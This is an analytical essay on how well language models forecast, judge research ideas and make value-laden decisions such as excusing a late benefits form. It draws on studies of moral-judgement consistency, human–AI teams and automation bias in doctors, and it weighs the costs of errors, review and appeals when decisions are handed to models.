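Some forecasting lessons that a person might need years of bad predictions to learn can also be given to a machine in a sentence. For example, Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

The bots may also have an advantage in feedback. According to Hindustan Times, a developer can give a bot only the information available before an event, check its forecast, change its instructions and repeat the exercise as often as necessary. A person cannot do this because they cannot forget how an election ended and predict it again. Repeated testing supplies the feedback in Kahneman and Klein's second condition much faster than a human career does, but it cannot satisfy their first condition. For questions about the next twenty years, there are also hardly any past forecasts old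 enough to learn from.

Someone choosing a policy also needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if she adopts it and what will happen if she doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind the best human forecasters. Better measurements were still some months away.

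Bots and professional forecasters may perform almost equally well partly because both are near the limit of what can be predicted. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the error comes from chance and people are already close to the limit. Chance adds a third component to the error formula, which neither experience nor computing power can reduce. The results so far fit that view, but they would look the same if the bots were still improving and only temporarily level with the professionals.

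### Research judgement

Researchers have to judge which questions are worth asking as well as which answers are right. Models do best at the second, narrower task. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked which of two research ideas would score better on a given test. On ideas about language processing, a system they had trained on thousands of earlier pairs with known results chose correctly 64% of the time. Human experts did so 49% of the time, no better than chance. Off-the-shelf models also did no better than chance. The training gave the system a kind of practice that few researchers get. A researcher tries perhaps a few dozen ideas in a career, and usually learns how a competing idea turned out only if somebody publishes it.

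That task meets all of Recht's conditions because it has two possible answers, everything is in writing, and performance is scored on average. Choosing ideas from scratch does not meet them all. In an earlier experiment, experts had rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang then recruited 43 researchers and assigned them ideas of both kinds to carry out. Each spent more than 100 hours on the work. When reviewers saw the finished projects, the scores of the model's ideas fell much more than those of the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The first group's experience had not kept them from overrating the model's ideas before anyone had carried them out.

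Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents on whole projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two then-unpublished papers, and the agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. The outcome was similar when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the choice of model mattered.

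Two projects are a very small sample, and the judges had their own way of answering the questions, which may have made them harder to please. But they also knew things the agents could not have read. People who have worked on a question for months remember what they tried and abandoned, which papers rarely mention. They have heard colleagues object to early versions, so they know which results would convince a sceptic and which would only look finished. Models could learn some of this if researchers published their failures and their reviewers' comments more often. The rest may depend on taste that researchers develop by making mistakes in front of people whose opinion they value, and two rejected projects cannot show how much of that taste a model needs.

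## Whether values can be learned from text

The authors who rejected the two AI-run projects relied on standards of what makes research worth doing, as well as on what they knew. Most decisions involve such standards. Suppose a woman returns a benefits form nine days late, and an officer has to decide whether to excuse her. The rules allow lateness for "good cause", and she has written that her father was in hospital. Facts about the hospital cannot show whether that is a good enough reason.

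People who think a machine should not make this decision because it lacks values may mean three different things:

- **It does not know what people value.** A language model might not recognise that looking after a sick parent counts as an excuse.
- **It does not apply values consistently.** It might excuse one claimant and refuse another who tells the same story in other words.
- **It does not hold values.** It loses nothing if the woman loses her home.

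Researchers can test what a model knows about values by checking whether it picks out the considerations that people find important, and they can test its consistency by rewording a case and seeing whether its answer changes. Testing its answers is unlikely to show whether it cares about those considerations. But the objection that a model doesn't care also assumes that caring improves decisions, and there is evidence from people about whether it does.

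### How text conveys values

People fill the web with complaints, apologies, advice and arguments about who behaved badly. To predict the replies to someone who admits reading her sister's diary, a model has to learn what readers will blame her for, even if nobody states a rule about diaries. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) recounts that, until recently, many researchers expected that programmers would have to write moral theory into a machine, or that the machine would have to infer values from people's choices.

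*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested four models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The models broadly shared people's preference for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to be more uncompromising. A low sampling temperature would have that effect because it works much like a majority vote.

More recent evidence is stronger. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* describes a test in which leading models listed the points that a good analysis of a moral case should cover. Their lists included 83% to 89% of the considerations in lists written by people.

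Listing the considerations in a tidy case is easier than noticing them in a messy one. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that most tests highlight the morally relevant facts in advance. The six models they tested generally did better than people without training in ethics on standard cases, but several did worse than people when the cases mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. A claimant who mentions the hospital only in the fourth paragraph of a letter about parking might therefore do better with an officer, though newer models may have improved.

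Post-training then adjusts which of the values in the text a model expresses, based on human raters' preferences and, at some companies, written principles. In 2022, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 on ratings from about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time on which of two answers was better.

### Whose values they are

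Most training text comes from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, as PsyPost notes in a report on research by the psychologist Mohammad Atari. In an earlier study, *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari and colleagues gave a GPT model an international survey of values and compared its answers with those of people in many countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's (a correlation of about −0.7).

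Post-training can replace one skew with another. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls. Models that had only been pretrained gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained on human ratings gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. Both represented people over 65 poorly.

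Models also differ from one another. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models on dilemmas about people with legally protected characteristics, in 50,400 trials. All nine favoured some groups over others, but which groups depended on the model and the dilemma. A benefits office that changed its model supplier could therefore change which groups its decisions favour without intending to.

More balanced training text would not settle whose values a model should follow. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, she rated how strongly each possible response served four duties, such as respect for the patient's autonomy, and chose the right response. The program needed a single answer per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed and could at best imitate the one who trained it.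 A language model learns from people on every side of a dispute, but it still has to give a claimant a yes or a no, and the choices people make in training it will affect which answer it gives.

### What a high rating shows

Readers tend to like the moral explanations that models write. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate explanations by GPT-4 and by university students without telling them which were which. The raters preferred GPT-4's, though students are not a demanding comparison. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful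 and correct than his. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the 900 raters saw no significant difference in nuance.

Some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training text. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem by using 20 columns published after the release of the GPT-4 model they tested. They also gave the model one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would matter less. Their 187 participants included 17 scholars and clergy with expertise in ethics. Participants rated the model's advice and Appiah's about equally useful, and when they had to choose between unlabelled answers, they picked the model's 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made such choices, too few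 to show a preference.

Readers' judgements of advice also depend on who they think wrote it. In a further experiment by Meincke and colleagues, readers preferred Appiah's advice in 53.2% of choices when labels showed who had written it, and in 46.3% when there were no labels. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found that people were less likely to agree with a moral judgement if they believed an AI had written it, regardless of who actually had.

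These ratings show that readers find a model's advice about as helpful as a respected columnist's. That has some value, since people often write to a columnist to hear considerations they had missed. The ratings do not show that the advice is right, because the raters could check it only against their own opinions. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the high ratings in their study to style.

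A good explanation may also have little to do with how the model reached its verdict. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities call this the facsimile problem in a 2026 Nature paper. They distinguish moral performance, which means giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means giving them for morally relevant reasons. The distinction matters in practice because they expect competence to be the best evidence that a system will keep performing well at scale. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May works, gives the example of allocating organs for transplant.

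Asking a model for its reasons does not solve the problem, because a model can rationalise a bias without mentioning it, as *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) points out. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives some evidence that models' explanations can fail to match their choices. It classified the explanations of 13 models on a well-known scale of moral development, on which most adults appeal to law and social order. Nearly all the explanations cited higher-stage principles such as universal rights, and some models used those principles to defend choices that belonged to a lower stage.

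### The same case in other words

Consistency is easier to test than correctness, because people who disagree about the right verdict can still agree that it should not depend on the phrasing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models of the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 generation with people in three studies of 285 to 491 participants. The models had a stronger omission bias, meaning they favoured doing nothing more often than people did when acting would break a moral rule but produce a better outcome.

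Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no". Such a model may say no both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet, so its advice depends on how the person words the question. The human participants did not show this bias. The results held for everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without post-training and concluded that both biases probably come from post-training. If so, unchecked web text is not the main cause of these biases, just as it is not the main cause of sycophancy.

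van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested rewording on a larger scale. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another model rewrote the posts, and four models from 2024 and 2025 judged who was at fault. The researchers also varied the instructions while leaving the post alone.

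| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same post judged again) | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| An irrelevant detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the post | 55% |

Trivial edits to a post changed the models' verdicts no more than asking the same question twice. Retelling the story from another point of view changed them much more. Some of that change may be reasonable, because the retelling also removed the forum's own vocabulary, which was a clue to which community's standards applied. The models blamed the narrator in 38% of cases when told to give a verdict first, but in 9% when given only the post. The 9% figure is less certain, because another model had to sort free-form replies into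 verdicts, and human annotators doing the same job agreed only 66% of the time. Four models designed to reason at length did little better, changing 19% of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

Presenting oneself favourably did not always help. One man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally assigned no blame, but three assigned it to him when the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

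Newer models vary widely. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) told 16 models about a repairman who cannot afford surgery for his daughter, and asked them to agree or disagree with statements such as "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store". American commercial models agreed with the first statement 40% of the time but disagreed with the second 98% of the time. Some of this gap probably came from confusion over what "disagree" referred to, since the models had to answer before giving reasons. Human coders read a sample of responses from all the dilemmas, including 102 that had been counted as endorsing an action, and found that 39 of those did not endorse it. In 25 of the 39, the model's reasoning opposed the action. A confused answer would still do harm in an office that recorded the verdict and ignored the reasoning.

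Elkins and Chun measured instability, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the gap between a model's highest and lowest rates of endorsement across four phrasings. GPT-5.1 scored 0.18 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. Letting Grok 4.1 reason reduced its score from 0.47 to 0.20. Two of the phrasings differed by more than the word "not", so these scores overstate the effect of negation alone.

Training can make a model more consistent without making it more independent of the user. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that was successfully trained to give the same verdict when the order of the material changed. But when each side of a conflict told the story in turn, the model sided with whoever was speaking in 44% of cases, compared with 45% before training. It also became slightly more likely to accept the user's description of the problem. Showing the untrained model four well-chosen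 examples reduced the siding to 27%, but it then accepted the user's description in 29% of posts, up from 5%.

### People are inconsistent in another way

Framing affects people's moral choices too. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), 72% of participants chose a programme that would save 200 of 600 people from a disease, but only 22% chose it when the description said that 400 would die. Expertise does little to prevent this. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2015 that professional philosophers, including ethics specialists, answered differently depending on the wording and order of the dilemmas, even when asked to reflect first.

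In a study by Garcia and colleagues, people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they would do it at a distance than when they would have to push someone. The study's two models, both from the GPT-3.5 family, showed the same pattern. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency, since many philosophers think pushing someone to his death really is worse.

Different officials also reach different decisions on the same case. In a 1974 study for the US Federal Judicial Center, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge sent identical files to 50 federal judges. The sentences they proposed for one extortionist ranged from three to twenty years in prison. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand (2013) studied applicants for American disability benefits, whose cases went to examiners more or less at random. They estimated that the outcome depended on the examiner for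 23% of applicants.

Using a single model would remove most of that variation. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96% of the posts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. But results would depend less on who reads the form and more on how applicants fill it in, which would favour those who write well or have help. It is unclear whether models are more sensitive to wording than officials are, except for the leaning towards "no", which Cheung and colleagues tested in both.

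### Whether caring makes decisions better

Quattrociocchi and colleagues base their "motivation" and "value" differences partly on emotion, which directs people's attention, marks some facts as important and gives a quick sense of risk. An officer who cares what happens to the claimant might decide better in at least three ways.

The officer might look harder at the case and notice that the claimant's last three forms were early. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Iris Murdoch describes a woman who thinks her daughter-in-law common and noisy, suspects that this is unfair, looks again, and comes to see her as fresh and spontaneous. Murdoch thought that much of moral life consists of such attention, which happens before people make a choice.

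Caring might also make him hesitate before refusing her, and he might see when to make an exception. Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that every law is general and will fit some cases badly. In such a case, he thought, a fair person decides as the lawmaker would have if he had known of it.

Evidence from brain injuries suggests that emotion contributes to judgement. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Antonio Damasio describes patients who kept their intelligence after damage to the front of the brain but lost much of their emotional response, and made disastrous decisions about work and money. One spent almost half an hour weighing up two dates for his next appointment.

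But strong feeling for one person can make a decision less fair to others. In a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, participants could move a seriously ill girl up a waiting list, ahead of children who were in greater need or had waited longer. Of those told to imagine her feelings, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those told to stay objective. Feelings that have nothing to do with a case can also affect the decision. Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan (2018) found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost, and that the effect came mainly from judges who had studied there.

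A personal stake also distorts judgement. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave people the same file on a road accident and assigned them to the injured man's side or the other driver's. When asked to predict what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, those on the injured man's side guessed about $14,500 higher on average. A benefits officer may also have a stake, for example if auditors check the claims he allows but not the ones he refuses. A model has no career to protect, and in Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did, although the models had nothing to lose by being generous.

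The case for caring therefore supports wanting the decision to be right for everyone it affects, which is narrower than having a stake in it. Most of these distortions come from self-interest, partiality or a bad mood. A system that looked closely, hesitated and made exceptions in the right places would give claimants the same practical benefit, whether or not it wanted anything. Current models do this unevenly. Kilov and colleagues found that they can miss relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Whether they hesitate also depends on what they are asked to produce. The models van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested withheld a verdict 21% of the time when given only the post, but almost never when the instructions asked for one.

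### The late form

The officer's decision about the late form looks like a single judgement of "good cause", but it has several parts.

| Question | Kind | What the officer brings | What a language model brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was her father in hospital when the form was due? | Fact | He can phone her or ask for a discharge letter | It can compare every date in a long file, but knows only what the file contains |
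| Will she lose her home if payments stop? | Prediction | He remembers similar claimants, but seldom hears what became of them | It has read about rent arrears; a formula built from past cases would probably do better |
| Is a parent's illness a good enough reason? | Value | He has his own sense of family duty and his office's habits | It has a broad picture of the excuses people accept, mostly from the societies that write the most |
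| How much worse is it to refuse an honest claimant than to excuse a dishonest one? | Value | He has an answer that he may never have put into words | It has an answer that depends on training and instructions, and that perhaps nobody chose |

The last question can decide the case even when everyone agrees on the others. Let *p* be the probability that her story is true, and suppose that refusing an honest claimant is *H* times as harmful as excusing a dishonest one. Refusing her does an expected harm of *p* × *H*, and excusing her does an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Excusing her is therefore better whenever

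*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *H*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *H* is 1 and the officer should excuse her only if her story is more likely true than not. If refusing an honest claimant is nine times as bad, he should excuse her whenever the probability is above 10%. Two officers who differ in this way would make opposite decisions even if both put the probability at 30%, and more information about hospitals would not make them agree unless it moved that probability above 50% or below 10%.

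Leaving aside who is legally responsible for the decision, neither experience nor web text gives anyone the authority to set *H*. A legislature or a department could set it openly, and officers and models could both apply it. But the rule might not cover cases its drafters did not foresee. Suppose the woman adds at the end of her letter that a neighbour wrote it for her. An attentive officer might wonder whether she can read the forms, and ring her to find out. A model could do the same if it gave the sentence enough weight and the system allowed it to ask a question before deciding.

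The neighbour's help could also change the result even if the facts stayed the same. He might write "she" where the claimant would have written "I", and changes of that kind altered about a quarter of the verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests. An office could test its own system for this fault by rewriting a few hundred old letters and comparing the decisions. It would learn more if it also gave both versions to its officers, with different officers reading each.

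## Which decisions to hand over, and on what terms

Suppose the benefits office tests a model on old letters and finds that it decides 95% of them correctly, the same share as its officers. The office still can't tell from that figure whether to hand the decisions over, because the harm from the other 5% depends on which way the mistakes go, how soon somebody notices them and whether anyone can undo them.

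A family can lose its home because of a wrong refusal, while a wrong excuse costs the office a few payments. Claimants appeal against refusals but have no reason to report that the office was too generous, so the office will find most of its wrong excuses only by auditing a random sample.

A claimant can appeal effectively only if she knows what to dispute. She can send proof if the office tells her that nothing on file shows her father was in hospital, but she can do very little if it tells her only that her claim scored 41 out of 100. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, but they are still useful to her if the office promises to reconsider whenever one of them turns out to be false.

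All this fits into one sum:

Cost per decision = cost of deciding + error rate × [share corrected × cost of correcting + share not corrected × harm done]

The figures in the table are invented. An officer's time costs £10 per form, and running the model costs almost nothing. Correcting an error costs £50, and an uncorrected error does £1,000 of harm.

| Decider | Error rate | Errors corrected | Cost per decision |
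|---|---|---|---|
| Officer, with reasons and an appeal | 5% | 60% | £31.50 |
| Model, without reasons | 5% | 20% | £40.50 |
| More accurate model, without reasons | 3% | 20% | £24.30 |
| Model, with reasons and an appeal | 5% | 60% | £21.50 |

The model that gives no reasons does worse than the officer, although it is equally accurate and much cheaper to run. Cutting its error rate to 3% helps less than giving claimants reasons and a chance to appeal.

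Checking costs money too. Suppose reviewing each of the model's decisions takes £10 of an officer's time and catches half the errors before they do harm. If claimants are given reasons and can appeal, an error costs £430 on average, so at an error rate of 5% the review saves about £10.75 per decision, just more than the £10 it costs. If the error rate falls to 3%, the saving drops to £6.45, and reviewing every form is no longer worthwhile. The office would then do better to review a random sample, plus the forms on which the model's confidence is lowest.

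### One false notice, a thousand decisions

That sum treats errors as if they happened one at a time. When one model makes every decision, they can all happen together.

Suppose someone posts a fake notice online announcing that a relative's illness no longer counts as good cause. A thousand officials each see it while deciding a different claim, and each independently has a 10% chance of being fooled. If one shared model decides all the claims instead, it has a 5% chance of being fooled.

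| | 1,000 independent officials | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 100 | 50 |
| What usually happens | Between about 80 and 120 errors | No errors |
| Chance of more than 150 errors | Less than one in a million | 5% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are wrong | Practically none | 5% |

If every error does the same harm, the model is better, because on average it makes half as many errors as the officials. But harm can grow faster than the number of errors. If the appeals staff can correct 150 wrong refusals before anyone loses a home, they can almost certainly correct all the officials' errors. When the notice fools the model, though, 850 claimants don't get help in time. The model therefore leaves an average of 42.5 errors uncorrected, compared with almost none for the officials, even though the officials are less accurate.

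But identical errors are much easier to find. An auditor who knows the rules and rereads 20 of the fooled model's refusals will find all 20 wrong, and the office can then reopen all 1,000. The same auditor would find about two errors in 20 of the officials' decisions and would not know which other decisions contained the remaining 98. A shared model is therefore most dangerous where nobody audits early or where the harm is permanent.

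Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong in this way without any language model. From 2015 the government's computers averaged people's yearly income over fortnights, and the government demanded money back from those whose benefits didn't match. The method was unlawful and produced false debts for hundreds of thousands of people. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had raised the problem before the scheme began, yet it lasted until 2019. Finding a shared error therefore helps only if the people in charge are willing to hear about it.

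Officials also make the same mistake when they rely on a common source, such as a manual, a training course or a manager's email. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a manager forwards the fake notice to all the officials, and that 90% of them then follow it. That creates a 5% risk of about 900 errors, nearly as bad as the model's worst case. For the average to stay at 100, the officials must also make about 58 errors when the manager doesn't forward the notice. Officials who all ask the same chatbot about the notice would be in a similar position.

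The model's errors may be less uniform than the example assumes, because the wording of each letter can change the model's decision. Dividing the claims among several models would help less than it seems to, since they have learned from many of the same copied sources. A simpler precaution is to start with 50 claims, audit them and wait for the appeals before handing over the rest.

### Putting a person in charge

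Many organisations try to avoid these problems by letting the model advise and a person decide. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision.

The differences here are in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54).

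Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which two tasks show the difference. The AI was equally accurate on both. The last column gives the share of cases in which the person, the AI or both would be right if their errors were independent. This is the highest accuracy a person could reach by always knowing whether to trust their own judgement or the AI's.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Best possible |
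|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for overruling the AI and would have done better by always accepting its answer. This weakens the case for a human veto as a safeguard, because an office is most likely to bring in a model where it is better than the staff.

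The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations. Chance helps whichever side does better in an experiment, so the "better of the two" looks a little better than it is. An office that hasn't tested both sides also doesn't know which one to use alone, and a combination at least protects it from choosing the worse one.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), by the same researchers, used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than the better of the two (−0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI's performance on its own. Some of the figures may be wrong because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, but the similarity to the earlier result makes the overall pattern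 more believable.

People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task, but only 3 of the experiments in the 2024 review had tried this design. This is a correlation, but it fits older evidence that people are better at noticing information than at combining it. In the benefits office, an officer could find out whether the father was in hospital while the model compared the dates with the rules.

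Feedback may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. Explanations from the AI were associated with better combined human–AI performance when participants also found out whether their answers were right, and with worse performance when they didn't. The researchers call the evidence tentative. If they are right, an officer who never hears what happened to a claimant will have trouble learning when to distrust the model, even if its explanations are good.

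### Doctors with good and bad advice

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a study of 50 doctors, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of them access to a language model and left the rest with their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors who didn't have it, so the doctors who did have it gained little of its advantage.

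Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tried to fix this with the same written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with the doctor's and criticised both. Of the 70 doctors, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who gave their own first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards, though part of that gain may be due to taking another look at the case. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score with its help.

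Doctors who gave their opinion first influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. Such a second opinion partly repeats the doctor's own, and a doctor who mistakes it for independent agreement will become too confident. A simple fix is for the software to withhold the doctor's opinion until the AI has given its own.

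In that trial, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of the second-opinion cases and fell in 8%. Other researchers have measured the harm more directly by planting errors in the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Half received advice with serious errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

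The doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the flawed advice didn't affect their scores on the three cases where the advice was sound, it lowered their scores on the other three by about 28 points. Since every doctor had access to the model, the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. An earlier simulation suggests it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that incorrect AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without help. It adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, which is when a reviewer matters most.

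Experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A useful tool would be wrong far less often. At an error rate of 5%, the inexperienced radiologists would lose about 3 percentage points overall, but nearly all of that loss would fall on the patients whose scans the tool had misread.

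Warnings can help doctors resist bad advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in half the cases. Some also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. But the researchers planted these errors, so the other models had a good chance of noticing them. The light might well have been green for a falsehood that all the models had learned from the web.

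Results from trials without planted errors are more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* tested AMIE, the Google system that earlier interviewed clinic patients, as an adviser to general cardiologists. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses but usually caught them, and cardiologists and AMIE together made fewer errors overall. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* checked whether specialists were copying from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could not distinguish notes written with PreA's help from those written without it. That makes wholesale copying unlikely, though a specialist could still have accepted a few wrong statements without changing the notes enough for the classifier to detect.

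### When a reviewer adds something

A reviewer adds information when she knows or can find out something the system didn't have. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a program that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A manager who opens the employee's file may find that the absences were legally protected leave. That fact overrides the flag, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. A manager who only rereads the timecards will reach the same conclusion as the program.

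Someone with no new facts can still help by judging independently. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions on claims right, and an officer whose errors are unrelated to the model's would get 800 right. If he decides without seeing the model's answers, he will disagree with it on 260 claims. The model will be right on 180 of those and wrong on 80, so letting him overrule it would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. But if the office sends the 260 disputed claims to someone who phones the claimants, it can find 80 of the model's 100 errors by investigating about a quarter of the claims.

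Now suppose the officer sees the model's answer first and accepts it 95% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. He will dispute only 50 cases, and on average 5 of them will be errors, so his review is mostly a formality. Most large offices have the conditions that produce this. The reviewer has two minutes, reads the same file as the model and has to write a justification only when he disagrees.

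When reviewers rarely disagree with a model, an office can't tell whether the model is good or the reviewers are careless. It could find out by mixing in some decisions it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test their screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Reviewers also miss problems that the machine doesn't flag. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. A manager who looks only at flagged employees will miss anyone the program should have flagged but didn't, and a doctor who waits for an alert may overlook a patient who doesn't trigger one.

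The model's role can also affect its answers. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, found 17 roles for language models in 113 papers on decisions involving both people and models. When they tried the roles on real clinical cases, changing the role could change the model's output and the resulting decision. An office that tests a model as a decider and then uses it as a critic therefore needs to test it again in that role.

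### Letting a model say yes

An organisation can let a model give some answers and reserve the others for people. The benefits office could let the model excuse late forms but not refuse them. If the model finds good cause, the claimant is paid the same day. If it doesn't, the form goes to an officer who can ring her. The most harmful error is a wrongful refusal, and under this arrangement an officer reviews every case before it is refused. Officers also spend their time on the claims where a phone call might change the result.

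This arrangement is vulnerable because the model relies only on claimants' unvetted statements, and people who learn which excuses work can share them online. The office would have to check the facts behind some of the approvals, perhaps by asking one claimant in twenty for a discharge letter. It could tolerate a few false excuses, because it can recover most of the money.

| Decision | Worst likely error | Finding and undoing it | Reasonable terms |
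|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding a claimant that a form is due | A needless letter | She can ignore it | Model alone, with occasional checks |
| Excusing a late form | Payments to someone dishonest | Random audits, then recovery | Model alone, with regular audits |
| Refusing a late form | An honest claimant loses her home | An appeal, if it is quick enough | Officer decides after contacting her |
| Advising on sore eyes | A delay in treating a serious disease | Hard for the patient to notice | Model advises, but sends him to a doctor if he has warning signs |

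Before the model could decide sore-eye cases, somebody would have to test whether it asks real patients about warning signs they don't mention, such as pain in bright light.

### Someone to answer for it

Some people would keep certain decisions with humans even if machines made fewer mistakes. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in "The responsibility gap" (2004) that someone can be held responsible for an action only if they could control it. Nobody, including its makers, fully controls what a learning system does. If such a system wrongly refuses a claim, there may be no one who can fairly be blamed.

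Most people seem to share this preference, though not necessarily the argument for it. The six-country survey described by Cambridge Judge Business School asked about promotions and layoffs as well as holidays. Explaining how algorithms work changed the answers only modestly.

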